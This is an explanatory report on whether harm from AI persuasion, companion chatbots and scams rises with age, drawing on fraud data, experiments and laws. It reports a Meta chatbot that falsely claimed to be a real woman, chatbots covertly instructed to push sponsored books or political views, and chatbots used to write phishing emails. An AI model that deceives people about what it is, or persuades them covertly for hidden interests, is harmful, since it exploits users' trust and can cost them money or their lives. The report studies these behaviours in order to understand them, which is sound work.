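In August 2025, Reuters reported on a 76-year-old man in New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. A Meta chatbot with the persona of a young woman flirted with him, assured him that it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died from his injuries. His cognitive impairment may have mattered more than his age.

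Kirk and colleagues cite lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users. One concerns a teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot, and another alleges that OpenAI put user engagement ahead of suicide prevention. These claims are allegations, and it is hard to separate a chatbot's influence from the distress that may have led someone to use it.

Cases like these show that serious harm is possible, but not how common it is or at what age it is most likely. Companion services have hundreds of millions of users, so a harm that affected one in a million would still produce hundreds of cases. More cases among teenagers might reflect greater use rather than greater susceptibility. Cases usually become public because a relative finds the conversations and speaks to a lawyer or journalist, and a lonely 80-year-old may have nobody to do this.

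## Scams, sales and other requests for action

People who believe a chatbot or grow attached to it lose money only if they act on what it tells them. The likelihood of acting can vary with age differently from the likelihood of believing, because acting also depends on money, habits, time pressure and the chance to check with someone else. In American fraud data, older people lose far more per scam than younger people, but the evidence that they fall for scams more often is weak.

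### From belief to payment

Suppose a chatbot leaves all three users from the earlier example equally convinced that the risky fund is safe. Only the 80-year-old is likely to lose much money, because she has savings that she can transfer today and nobody at home to ask. The 16-year-old can lose £300 at most, and the 45-year-old mentions the fund to her husband, who looks it up and finds a warning.

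For a single request, the chance that someone believes it and pays is:

P(believe and pay) = P(believe) × P(pay | believe)

Suppose 20% of 25-year-olds and 10% of 75-year-olds believe a request for money. Of those who believe it, 25% of the younger people and 60% of the older people have the money and send it. Then 5% of all the 25-year-olds and 6% of all the 75-year-olds pay, even though the older group is half as likely to believe the request.

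Some people also pay without being convinced. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) describes criminals who pose as bank staff and tell people to move their money at once to protect it. A frightened person may do so while still doubting the story, because ignoring a real theft seems worse than obeying a false alarm. Habits such as making large payments only at a bank counter can protect people, because the trip gives them time to think and a clerk may ask questions.

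Beliefs and actions can also diverge in chatbot experiments, as they did among the Indian participants in the study by Akbulut and colleagues.

### Reported losses by age

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, published its latest annual report on fraud against older adults in October 2026. According to Inland News Today, people aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, up from $600 million in 2020. Investment scams accounted for $1.06 billion of the 2025 total, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026).

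The 6% of older victims who lost $100,000 or more (6,769 people) accounted for 70% of the total losses, an average of about $310,000 each. The other 94% lost about $8,500 on average, but most reported losses were under $1,000, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026).

The FBI collects complaints about internet crime separately. The table uses its figures for 2025, from the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The averages include complaints in which nobody lost money.

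| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,000 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $39,000 |

The average loss rises with every age band, but the number of complaints does not. Americans aged 60 or over outnumber those in their forties by about two to one but filed only 20% more complaints, so people in their forties filed more complaints per person.

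The age pattern also depends on the crime. People in their twenties filed 22,061 complaints about sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish someone's intimate pictures, compared with 6,121 from people aged 60 and over. Job scams produced the most complaints among people in their thirties. Older adults are more likely than younger adults to report losing money to fake technical support, according to The Active Age's *Scams against older adults have quadrupled since 2020*.

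### Who reports a scam

The FTC also publishes the share of fraud reports that involve a loss and the median loss among people who lost money. The table compares these figures for the youngest and oldest people who filed reports. The national figures, apparently for 2024, come from *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*. The 2025 figures for Illinois come from a chart by Shimpi, *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often*.

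| Place and age | Reports that involved a loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 19 and under | 51% | $189 |
| United States, 80 and over | 21% | $1,650 |
| Illinois, 19 and under | 41.5% | $129 |
| Illinois, 80 and over | 16.0% | $1,500 |

The gap in median losses is smaller when the youngest and oldest age groups are left out. In 2024 the median loss was about $417 for people in their twenties and $1,000 for those in their seventies, according to AARP, an American advocacy group for people over 50.

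These percentages cover only people who filed a report, so they don't show that teenagers are more than twice as likely as people over 80 to fall for a scam. Suppose that scammers approach 1,000 people in each group, 50 in each group lose money, and half of those victims report it. Among those who lost nothing, 2.5% of the teenagers and 10% of the older people report the attempt. The FTC then receives about 49 reports from teenagers and 120 from older people, including 25 from each group that involve a loss. Losses therefore appear in 51% of the teenagers' reports and 21% of the older people's, as in the national data, even though the two groups are equally likely to fall for a scam.

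The recent rise in this percentage also suggests that it is a poor measure of susceptibility. For all ages combined, it rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, according to the FTC. People are unlikely to have become that much easier to deceive in a year, so the scams, or the reasons people report them, probably changed.

Many victims never report their losses. The FTC estimates that people aged 60 and over lost between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025 (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*). The $3 billion they reported is between 2.5% and 22% of that estimated total. The range is wide because the FTC does not know how often people report losses, especially large ones.

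Under-reporting distorts age comparisons if it varies with age, and it could hide more victims among either the young or the old. The FBI notes that shame and fear often stop victims of sextortion, many of them young, from seeking help. An older victim might stay silent for fear that her children will take over her finances, and someone with dementia may not notice that money is missing.

Even reported losses often can't be assigned to an age group. In 2025, the FTC received reports of $15.9 billion in losses from people of all ages. AARP attributes $4.3 billion of this to people aged 50 and over and $2.3 billion to younger adults, leaving more than half of the total unassigned.

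### Are older people defrauded more often?

Ten years before these figures, the psychologists Ross, Grossmann and Schryer (2014) disputed the belief that fraud is mainly a problem of old age in *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion, There Is No Compelling Evidence*. They argued that researchers had inferred too much from laboratory studies of ageing, which showed declines in memory and other abilities that could make older people easier to cheat. But as Ross told Infotel (2014), "they never actually assess consumer fraud".

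Ross and colleagues suggested that the inference fails because old age may also protect people in everyday life. For instance, a retired woman may recognise a trick she has seen before, or buy less from strangers. If so, she could do worse than a 30-year-old on a memory test and still lose money to fraud less often.

Some survey evidence suggests that older people report less fraud. *Exploring the Risks and Consequences of Elder Fraud Victimization* used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, to examine fraud between 2008 and 2012. In the pooled sample, 5% said they had been victims in the previous five years, less than half the rate in a separate estimate for all adults in 2011. Within the sample, the oldest respondents were also less likely to report fraud than the younger ones.

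Surveys like this include people who never complained to an agency, but they still rely on victims knowing and remembering that they were cheated. If the oldest people forget more frauds or fail to recognise them, their true rate will be higher than the rate they report. The comparison with all adults is also rough, because estimates of fraud depend heavily on how surveys define it and what period they cover.

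The most direct contrary evidence comes from an American survey published by the FINRA Investor Education Foundation in 2013. According to DeLiema (2018), it found that more than 80% of adults had received a potentially fraudulent offer, and that older people were particularly likely to be targeted and more likely to lose money when targeted. Comparing losses among people who all received an offer comes closer to measuring susceptibility than counting victims does. But older people may also have received different or more frequent offers, and they are more likely to have savings to invest. A younger person with no money may believe the same offer without losing anything.

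*Consumer Fraud against Older Adults in Digital Society* (Kemp and Erades Pérez, 2023), which uses more recent European data, found that older adults were at higher risk of fraud, especially identity theft, but were less affected by online fraud. Their higher risk of identity theft is weak evidence that they are easier to persuade, because a criminal can often steal someone's details without persuading the victim to do anything.

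Ross and colleagues' argument concerned how often older people become victims, so the growth in large losses since 2020 does not refute it either. Their position remains defensible for fraud as a whole, though not necessarily for every kind. American states and the federal government have passed many laws to protect older people from scams. Toomey (2023), in *The Age of Fraud*, observes that they did so without a thorough understanding of whether older people are defrauded more often.

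AI could weaken one protection that experience provides, because chatbots can write scam emails without the clumsy phrasing and misspellings that people have learned to distrust.

### Phishing emails written by chatbots

Phishing emails try to get people to click on a malicious link or give away personal information. In 2025, Harvard researcher Fred Heiding and Reuters sent nine such emails, written with five chatbots, to 108 older Americans who had volunteered. About 11% of the volunteers clicked, according to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*.

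With a sample of this size, the true rate among similar volunteers could be between about 6% and 18%. The results are even weaker evidence about individual chatbots. Emails written with Meta AI, Grok and Claude got clicks, while those written with ChatGPT and DeepSeek did not. But if each email went to about a dozen people, an email with a true click rate of 11% would still get none about a quarter of the time.

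The test had no younger group, so it cannot show whether older people are more likely to click. Adding a younger group of the same size would have helped only if the difference was large. About 25% of the younger people would have had to click for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

An earlier study led by Heiding found that ChatGPT's phishing emails were as effective as those written by people, but its participants were university students (Carrier Management, 2025). Comparing their click rate with the older volunteers' would not isolate the effect of age, because the two studies also used different emails and recruited people differently.

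Clicking is only a first step towards losing money. A person may follow a link out of curiosity and close the page without entering a password. The older volunteers had also agreed to take part in research, so they may have been more alert than usual, or more trusting than older people who don't volunteer.

### Cloned voices and false romance

A scam that builds trust over weeks, or imitates someone the victim already trusts, may have a different age pattern from a single email. In the FBI's data, older people report more romance scams and lose more on average. People in their fifties filed about twice as many complaints as people in their twenties and lost 2.6 times as much per complaint. People aged 60 and over lost $584 million, according to HousingWire, or 63% of all reported romance scam losses.

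The increase in complaints could mean that older people are more easily drawn into false relationships, perhaps because more of them are widowed or lonely. It could also mean that criminals approach them more often because they have more money. Complaints do not show how many people ignored an approach.

The FBI attributes only a small part of these losses to AI. In 2025, victims reported losing more than $19 million to romance and similar confidence scams with a likely link to AI. They also lost more than $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. Reported losses linked to AI were much larger in investment scams, at $632 million.

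These figures are probably too low, because victims can report AI only if they notice it. Age differences in noticing could also distort comparisons between age groups. Older adults are worse than younger ones at recognising AI-generated voices, so they might lose more money to cloned voices yet mention AI less often when they complain. Among complainants aged 17 or younger, 2.7% reported something related to AI, compared with 2.2% of complainants overall. This difference could reflect how often minors encountered AI or how readily they recognised it.

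A caller who poses as a grandson in trouble will mostly call people old enough to have a grandson. Older people would make up most of the victims of this scam even if 30-year-olds and 80-year-olds were equally likely to believe a familiar voice. So losses to cloned voices would not show that older people are more persuadable, even if every victim realised that AI had been used.

### A chatbot that promotes products

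Legal selling also depends on persuading people to act, and is easier to study experimentally. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one from a catalogue. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who chose without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

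Participants were randomly assigned to a search engine or one of four chatbot versions. Afterwards they said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The last column shows the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
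|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chatbots instructed to persuade raised the rate at which participants chose sponsored books by about 39 percentage points compared with the search engine. A chatbot without those instructions made no significant difference. The rate was about 6 points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. The chatbots praised sponsored books and added caveats to the others or described them blandly. Playing down the alternatives predicted participants' choices more strongly than praise did, although the researchers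 did not vary these tactics at random.

Salvi and colleagues then offered participants $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. After the researchers explained the promotion, the share who kept it fell by about 5 points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot. Most people who had chosen the book still wanted it, so the chatbot seems to have changed their preferences as well as their clicks.

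The researchers published comparisons between versions and between AI models, but not between age groups. The sample included 121 people aged 18 to 24 and 129 aged 65 or over, or about 26 older people per version. In a comparison of the persuasive chatbot with the search engine, the effect would have to differ by about 36 points between people over and under 65, nearly the whole average effect, for there to be an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Splitting the sample into younger and older halves would reduce the detectable difference to about 18 points. The researchers plan to release their data, so others could test for a difference of that size.

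An experiment like this has an advantage over fraud statistics for studying age. Everyone receives the same offer and nobody needs savings to accept it, so wealth and access to a bank account cannot create an age difference. But the low stakes limit what it can show, because an 80-year-old who readily accepts a chatbot's choice of thriller may examine its choice of investment fund much more carefully.

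### More victims or larger losses?

The FBI's figures can separate how often people complain from how much they lose:

Losses per person = complaints per person × average loss per complaint

People aged 60 and over filed about 0.6 times as many complaints per head as people in their forties but lost about 2.2 times as much per complaint, so their losses per head were about 1.3 times as high. This assumes that both groups are equally likely to report a crime and to give their age when they do.

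Older people lose more money partly because they have more wealth. Baby boomers, now aged about 62 to 80, hold about 51% of American wealth, compared with 11% for millennials, according to Novak. A 25-year-old who loses $417 may therefore lose a larger share of her savings than a 75-year-old who loses $1,000. But she also has decades of wages ahead to replace it, while a retired person who loses $300,000 may never recover.

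It is still unclear whether older adults are more likely than younger adults to comply with the same request. The FINRA survey suggests that they are, while the Health and Retirement Study suggests that fraud becomes less common in later life. Romance scams are the clearest case in which both complaints and losses rise with age, but nobody knows how much of the rise is due to susceptibility and how much to criminals' choice of targets.

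## How exposure changes who is most at risk

Someone who would follow any advice from a chatbot is at no risk if she never uses one. Most experiments on AI persuasion can't show how exposure affects risk, because researchers pay every participant to have the conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates receiving a message from accepting it, as McGuire did. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is the harder part of persuasion. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods.

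### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best evidence on exposure comes from a study that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran outside the laboratory, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot platform similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups.

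For the next eight weeks, the 1,422 people in the stealth group used a chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), which is regular cash payments to everyone. It could raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the user was discussing something related, such as jobs or taxes. A control group of 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 did too, but they also had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

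Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and many everyday topics lead to it. The table shows how far each approach moved people towards the side the chatbot argued for.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to UBI, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
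| Attitudes to UBI, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Position on paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect on attitudes was only just statistically significant, and the 1-point shift on the monthly payment could easily be due to chance.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the platform for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention UBI at least once. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

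### Why the covert arguments had so little effect

Low exposure explains only part of the gap between the two approaches. Some mentions of UBI did not argue the intended side. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of receiving at least one argument for that side by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instructions affected only the people who received such an argument, then:

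Effect among people reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The overt conversation had roughly ten times the effect of covert persuasion. A factor of about two arose because some covert arguments never reached people, and a factor of about five because the people they did reach responded less strongly.

The response was probably weaker partly because the covert arguments were brief. The sentences that named UBI had a median total of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Some of the effect may also have faded, since people could have seen the covert arguments weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations. But these people were not a random group, so they may have differed in other ways.

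Hearing persuasive arguments more often did not clearly change people's attitudes more. Velez and colleagues used conversations from before the experiment to predict how many chances each person would give the chatbot to persuade them. The third with the most predicted chances had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their attitudes did not change more.

The stealth group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might therefore lose customers, although the hidden instructions did not measurably reduce use of the platform during the experiment.

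### Age in the field experiment

Velez and colleagues planned comparisons of 17 subgroups in advance. They report larger effects among the heaviest users of their platform and among people who had used AI moderately before the study, but could not distinguish most of the differences between subgroups from chance. According to the appendix, about 19% of participants were aged 18 to 29 and 20% were 65 or over, but neither the text nor the tables give persuasive effects by age.

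Comparing the effect of covert persuasion in the younger and older halves of the sample would reveal little, because the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference were at least about 0.10 standard deviations, three times the average effect. For the overt conversation, the same comparison could detect a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations, two-fifths of that conversation's average effect, so it would be a more useful test of whether susceptibility varies with age.

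The conversation logs could also show whether the chatbot raised UBI more often with younger or older people. But participants received $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which probably made use more similar across ages than it normally is.

### Companions, scams and minors

Only about 0.7% of the conversations on the platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections, so a chatbot that discusses politics only when the subject comes up naturally will rarely have an opportunity. A lack of opportunities limits other kinds of persuasion less.

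People who ask a chatbot for advice give it an opportunity to persuade them. In a pilot on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had hidden instructions to argue to a randomly chosen group that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the other participants a balanced account. The hidden instructions shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion can thus have a larger effect when the user is already discussing the subject, as the 80-year-old would be if she asked a chatbot where to invest her savings.

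Companion chatbots have many opportunities to persuade because their users often talk about their own lives. The experiment tested a general assistant, so it provides little evidence about persuasion by a chatbot that someone regards as a friend. The effect was larger among people who trusted the platform (0.060 standard deviations) than among those who did not (0.021), but this difference could be due to chance.

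Scammers choose whom to contact and what to talk about. They also have less reason than a chatbot company to worry about putting people off, since a scam can be profitable even if 99 people in 100 recognise it. And they can use AI-written emails or cloned voices to reach people who have never opened a chatbot.

The experiment included only registered voters aged 18 and over, so it cannot show how often a chatbot would have opportunities to persuade 14-year-olds or how they would respond.

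### Who uses chatbots, and for what

The table combines two American surveys. The adult figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which covered 5,119 people in February 2026. The teenage figures come from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which covered 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025. All percentages are shares of the whole age group, including people who don't use chatbots.

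| Use of chatbots | 13–17 | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | 64% | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Daily use | About 30% | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Searching for information | 57% | 54% | 53% | 37% | 20% |
| Medical advice | No figure | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| Emotional support or advice | 12% | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| Companionship | No figure | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

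Daily AI use is about as common among people aged 30 to 49 as among younger people, then falls steeply with age. Using AI for emotional support appears to be most common in the twenties, not the teens, though this compares two surveys taken several months apart. British figures also suggest a peak in early adulthood. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reports that 19% of AI users aged 25 to 34 use it for conversation, compared with 12% of all adult users (*Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles*, 2026). Among British children aged 8 to 17, 11% have used AI as a friend or someone to talk to (Ofcom, *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation*, 2026).

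The age pattern changes when only chatbot users are counted. About 48% of American users aged 65 and over ask for medical advice, compared with 41% of users under 30. About 9% of the older group and 30% of the younger group ask for emotional support. Older users may therefore be more exposed to bad advice than to unhealthy attachment.

Broad age bands hide large differences in AI use among the oldest and youngest people. The British government's technology department, DSIT (2026), surveyed about 30,700 people aged 16 and over. At least 75% of those under 45 had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 18% of those aged 75 to 84 and 8% of those aged 85 and over. Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet nearly half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or AI companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI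 chatbot or companion* (2026).

### How quickly the age pattern changes

Figures like these go out of date within a year or two. AARP found that the share of Americans aged 50 and over who used generative AI doubled from 9% in 2023 to 18% in 2024. Its next survey found that 30% of this age group used AI in 2025, though only 19% used platforms such as ChatGPT or Copilot. In Britain, Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025) reported that 31% of adults had used AI tools. A year later Ofcom found that 54% had, but it had also changed its survey methods.

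AI use grows at different rates in different age groups, so the age pattern changes as total use rises. In 2023, 33% of Americans under 30 and 4% of those aged 65 and over had used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 19%. Young adults went from about eight times as likely as older people to have used it to about three times as likely. Pew changed its question wording in 2026, which may explain part of this shift, but the ratio had already fallen to about six by 2025.

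The mix of older people who use chatbots is probably changing too. The few who tried ChatGPT in 2023 may have been unusually comfortable with technology, and later users may be less so. In 2026, only about a quarter of chatbot users aged 65 and over felt very or extremely confident using them, compared with almost half of users under 30. An experiment on older chatbot users in 2023 could therefore be a poor guide to older users now. People who started using chatbots at 62 will also soon join the 65-and-over group, and will probably keep using them.

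### Three ways to rank the age groups

Once exposure is included, the most susceptible age group may not have the highest risk or the most cases of harm. The table uses invented numbers for a population of 1,000 people over one year. Exposure is the proportion of an age group that encounters a harmful persuasive attempt, and "harm if exposed" is the proportion of those people who are harmed.

Risk per person = exposure × harm if exposed

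Expected cases = number of people × risk per person

| Age | People | Exposure | Harm if exposed | Risk per person | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–17 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 12% | 12 |
| 18–29 | 200 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 8% | 16 |
| 30–59 | 450 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 4% | 18 |
| 60–74 | 180 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 6% | 10.8 |
| 75 and over | 70 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 8% | 5.6 |

People aged 75 and over are the most susceptible, since 40% of those who encounter an attempt at AI persuasion come to harm. But few people that age encounter one, so teenagers have a higher risk per person than they do. People aged 30 to 59 have the lowest risk per person but the most cases, because there are so many of them.

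The number of cases in each age band also depends on where the band begins and ends. The midlife band covers 30 years and the teenage band only five. If the 18 midlife cases were spread evenly over three ten-year bands, each would have six cases, half as many as the teenage band.

The ranking changes again if it accounts for the size of each loss. If each harmed teenager lost £300 and each harmed person over 75 lost £10,000, teenagers would lose £3,600 in total and people over 75 would lose £56,000.

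A modest rise in exposure could also change which age group has the highest risk per person. Even if nobody became easier to persuade, a rise in exposure from 0.2 to 0.3 among people aged 75 and over would bring their risk up to the teenagers' 12%. At an exposure of 0.4, it would be 16%. If attempts reached every age group equally, as some scam calls might, the oldest people would have the highest risk.

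These calculations assume that people reached by a persuasion attempt are as susceptible as others their age. In the field experiment, heavier users of the platform responded more. But Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and such people's views are usually the hardest to change.

Suppose the 14 people over 75 who encounter an attempt are at ease with computers, and only 20% of them come to harm. The expected number of cases is then 2.8, rather than the 5.6 expected at the average rate of 40%. For the average across all 70 people to remain 40%, the rate among the other 56 must be 45%. If 14 of those 56 start using chatbots and encounter an attempt, they add 6.3 expected cases. Exposure doubles from 14 people to 28, but the expected number of cases more than triples, from 2.8 to 9.1.

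## What an uneven age profile means for targeted safeguards

Chatbot laws that single out an age group nearly always protect people under 18, and a few also protect older people. But in the earlier example of 1,000 people in five age bands, minors suffer only 19% of the expected harms, and minors and people aged 60 and over together suffer 46%. A light safeguard for everyone could prevent more harm in that population than a stricter one for either group. Starting with minors would make sense if vulnerability fell steadily from childhood onwards. Burdensome safeguards are easier to justify for people at high risk, if anyone can identify those people.

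### Chatbot laws

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts the person's behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that "age" covers both children and older people, for different reasons. Children may misread the intentions behind an AI system and grow attached to it. Older people may have reduced cognitive capacities or struggle with the technology, which can leave them open to scams.

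The ban would probably apply to a chatbot that picks out confused pensioners and sells them worthless investments, but not to one that exploits a 45-year-old's loneliness, because the guidelines say that anyone can be lonely. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques, which protects people of all ages, might cover that case. Neither ban requires proof that the company intended the effect. Both allow persuasion that is transparent, compatible with free and informed consent, and within the law, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

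The Act also contains a protection for everyone. According to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026), since August 2026 companies have had to make clear to consumers that a chatbot is an AI.

California has two laws on companion chatbots. The first, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It requires operators to refer users of any age who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

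The second, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, will replace the rules for minors with much stricter ones. The governor signed it in September 2026, but most of its duties start in July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, a child's chatbot will not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications, and it will have time limits. A June version of the bill set these at one hour per conversation and two hours a day. Operators must also take reasonable steps to prevent excessive flattery and manipulative replies that foster reliance (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). An operator that excludes children avoids nearly all of these duties.

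New York's governor signed a similar law in October 2026 (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027 and prohibits 12 chatbot behaviours, including flattery and simulated emotional relationships. Operators must remove these features or establish that the user is an adult, according to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026). A US Senate bill, S. 3062, would go further and bar everyone under 18 from AI companions, according to the text on Bill Sponsor.

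These American rules would suit a risk that dropped at 18 and then stayed low. Lawmakers may have other reasons for choosing that age, since adults have a right to take risks that children don't. A law for minors can therefore be justified even if 17-year-olds are no easier to persuade than 25-year-olds, but it isn't evidence that adults are safe. The California committee cites a Stanford study in which a single conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict, and notes that such effects are not limited to vulnerable people.

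China's rules on companion chatbots, in force since July 2026, protect all users and add extra protections for minors and older people. Providers may not induce emotional dependence or use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions (郭, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, 2026). They must show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a pop-up when they detect signs of dependence (Xinhua, *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots*, 2026). They must also step in when a user shows extreme emotion or may suffer a major financial loss (吳, *中國擬人化AI服務新規上路 防範情感操縱成企業合規新挑戰*, 2026). Minors may not have AI romantic partners or virtual relatives (Sixth Tone, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, 2026), and older users must receive risk warnings and support (吳, 2026).

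Xinhua quotes a psychologist at Fudan University who says that children and older adults grow attached to AI more easily than other people. That may be true, but no published experiment has compared attachment in children, middle-aged adults and people over 75.

### Company limits and fraud rules

Some companies have set their own limits for minors. In November 2025 the companion service Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether a ChatGPT account belongs to a minor from clues such as the times of day it is active. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get stricter settings, and adults who get these by mistake can prove their age with a selfie.

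Most protections for older people come from financial regulation and apply whether or not a scammer used AI. Since 2018, a rule from the US brokerage regulator FINRA has allowed brokers to pause a withdrawal if they reasonably suspect financial exploitation. The rule covers customers aged 65 and over, and younger adults who cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment.

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. A firm can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, and it can deduct up to £100 from a reimbursement. It can do neither if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the fraud harder to resist. The rules use the FCA's broad definition of vulnerability, under which a recently bereaved 45-year-old might qualify and a healthy 80-year-old might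 not.

| Safeguard | Status in December 2026 | Age pattern it fits |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | In force | High at both ends |
| EU duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI | In force | Any |
| California's SB 243, rules for known minors | In force | Drop at 18 |
| California's Adam's Law | Signed, most duties from July 2027 | Drop at 18 |
| New York's chatbot law | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Drop at 18 |
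| China's companion rules | In force | High at both ends, with some risk at every age |
| FINRA's rule on suspicious withdrawals | In force since 2018 | Rise at 65 |
| British fraud reimbursement | In force since 2024 | Any |

### Four designs in the same population

The five-band example can be used to compare four safeguard designs: a minimum age, protection at both ends of life, protection triggered by signs of risk, and protection for everyone. The population has 62.4 expected cases of harm a year. To make the comparison fair, suppose each design halves the risk of the people it covers.

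The third design also needs a detector, such as software that flags people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night. Suppose a good detector flags 60% of the people who would otherwise come to harm, a poor one flags 30%, and both wrongly flag 10% of everyone else.

| Design | People covered | Share of harms reached | Cases prevented | People covered per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors only | 100 | 19% | 6.0 | 17 |
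| Minors and people aged 60 and over | 350 | 46% | 14.2 | 25 |
| Signs of risk, good detector | 131 | 60% | 18.7 | 7 |
| Signs of risk, poor detector | 113 | 30% | 9.4 | 12 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100% | 31.2 | 32 |

Protecting everyone prevents half of all harm, more than any other design. Even a perfectly enforced minimum age would prevent only the 12 cases among minors. Real age limits are less effective, because many American children use chatbots before the usual minimum age of 13.

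A minimum age also denies young people the benefits of the product. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that another new California law, on social media, would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) similarly argues against blanket bans on chatbots and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

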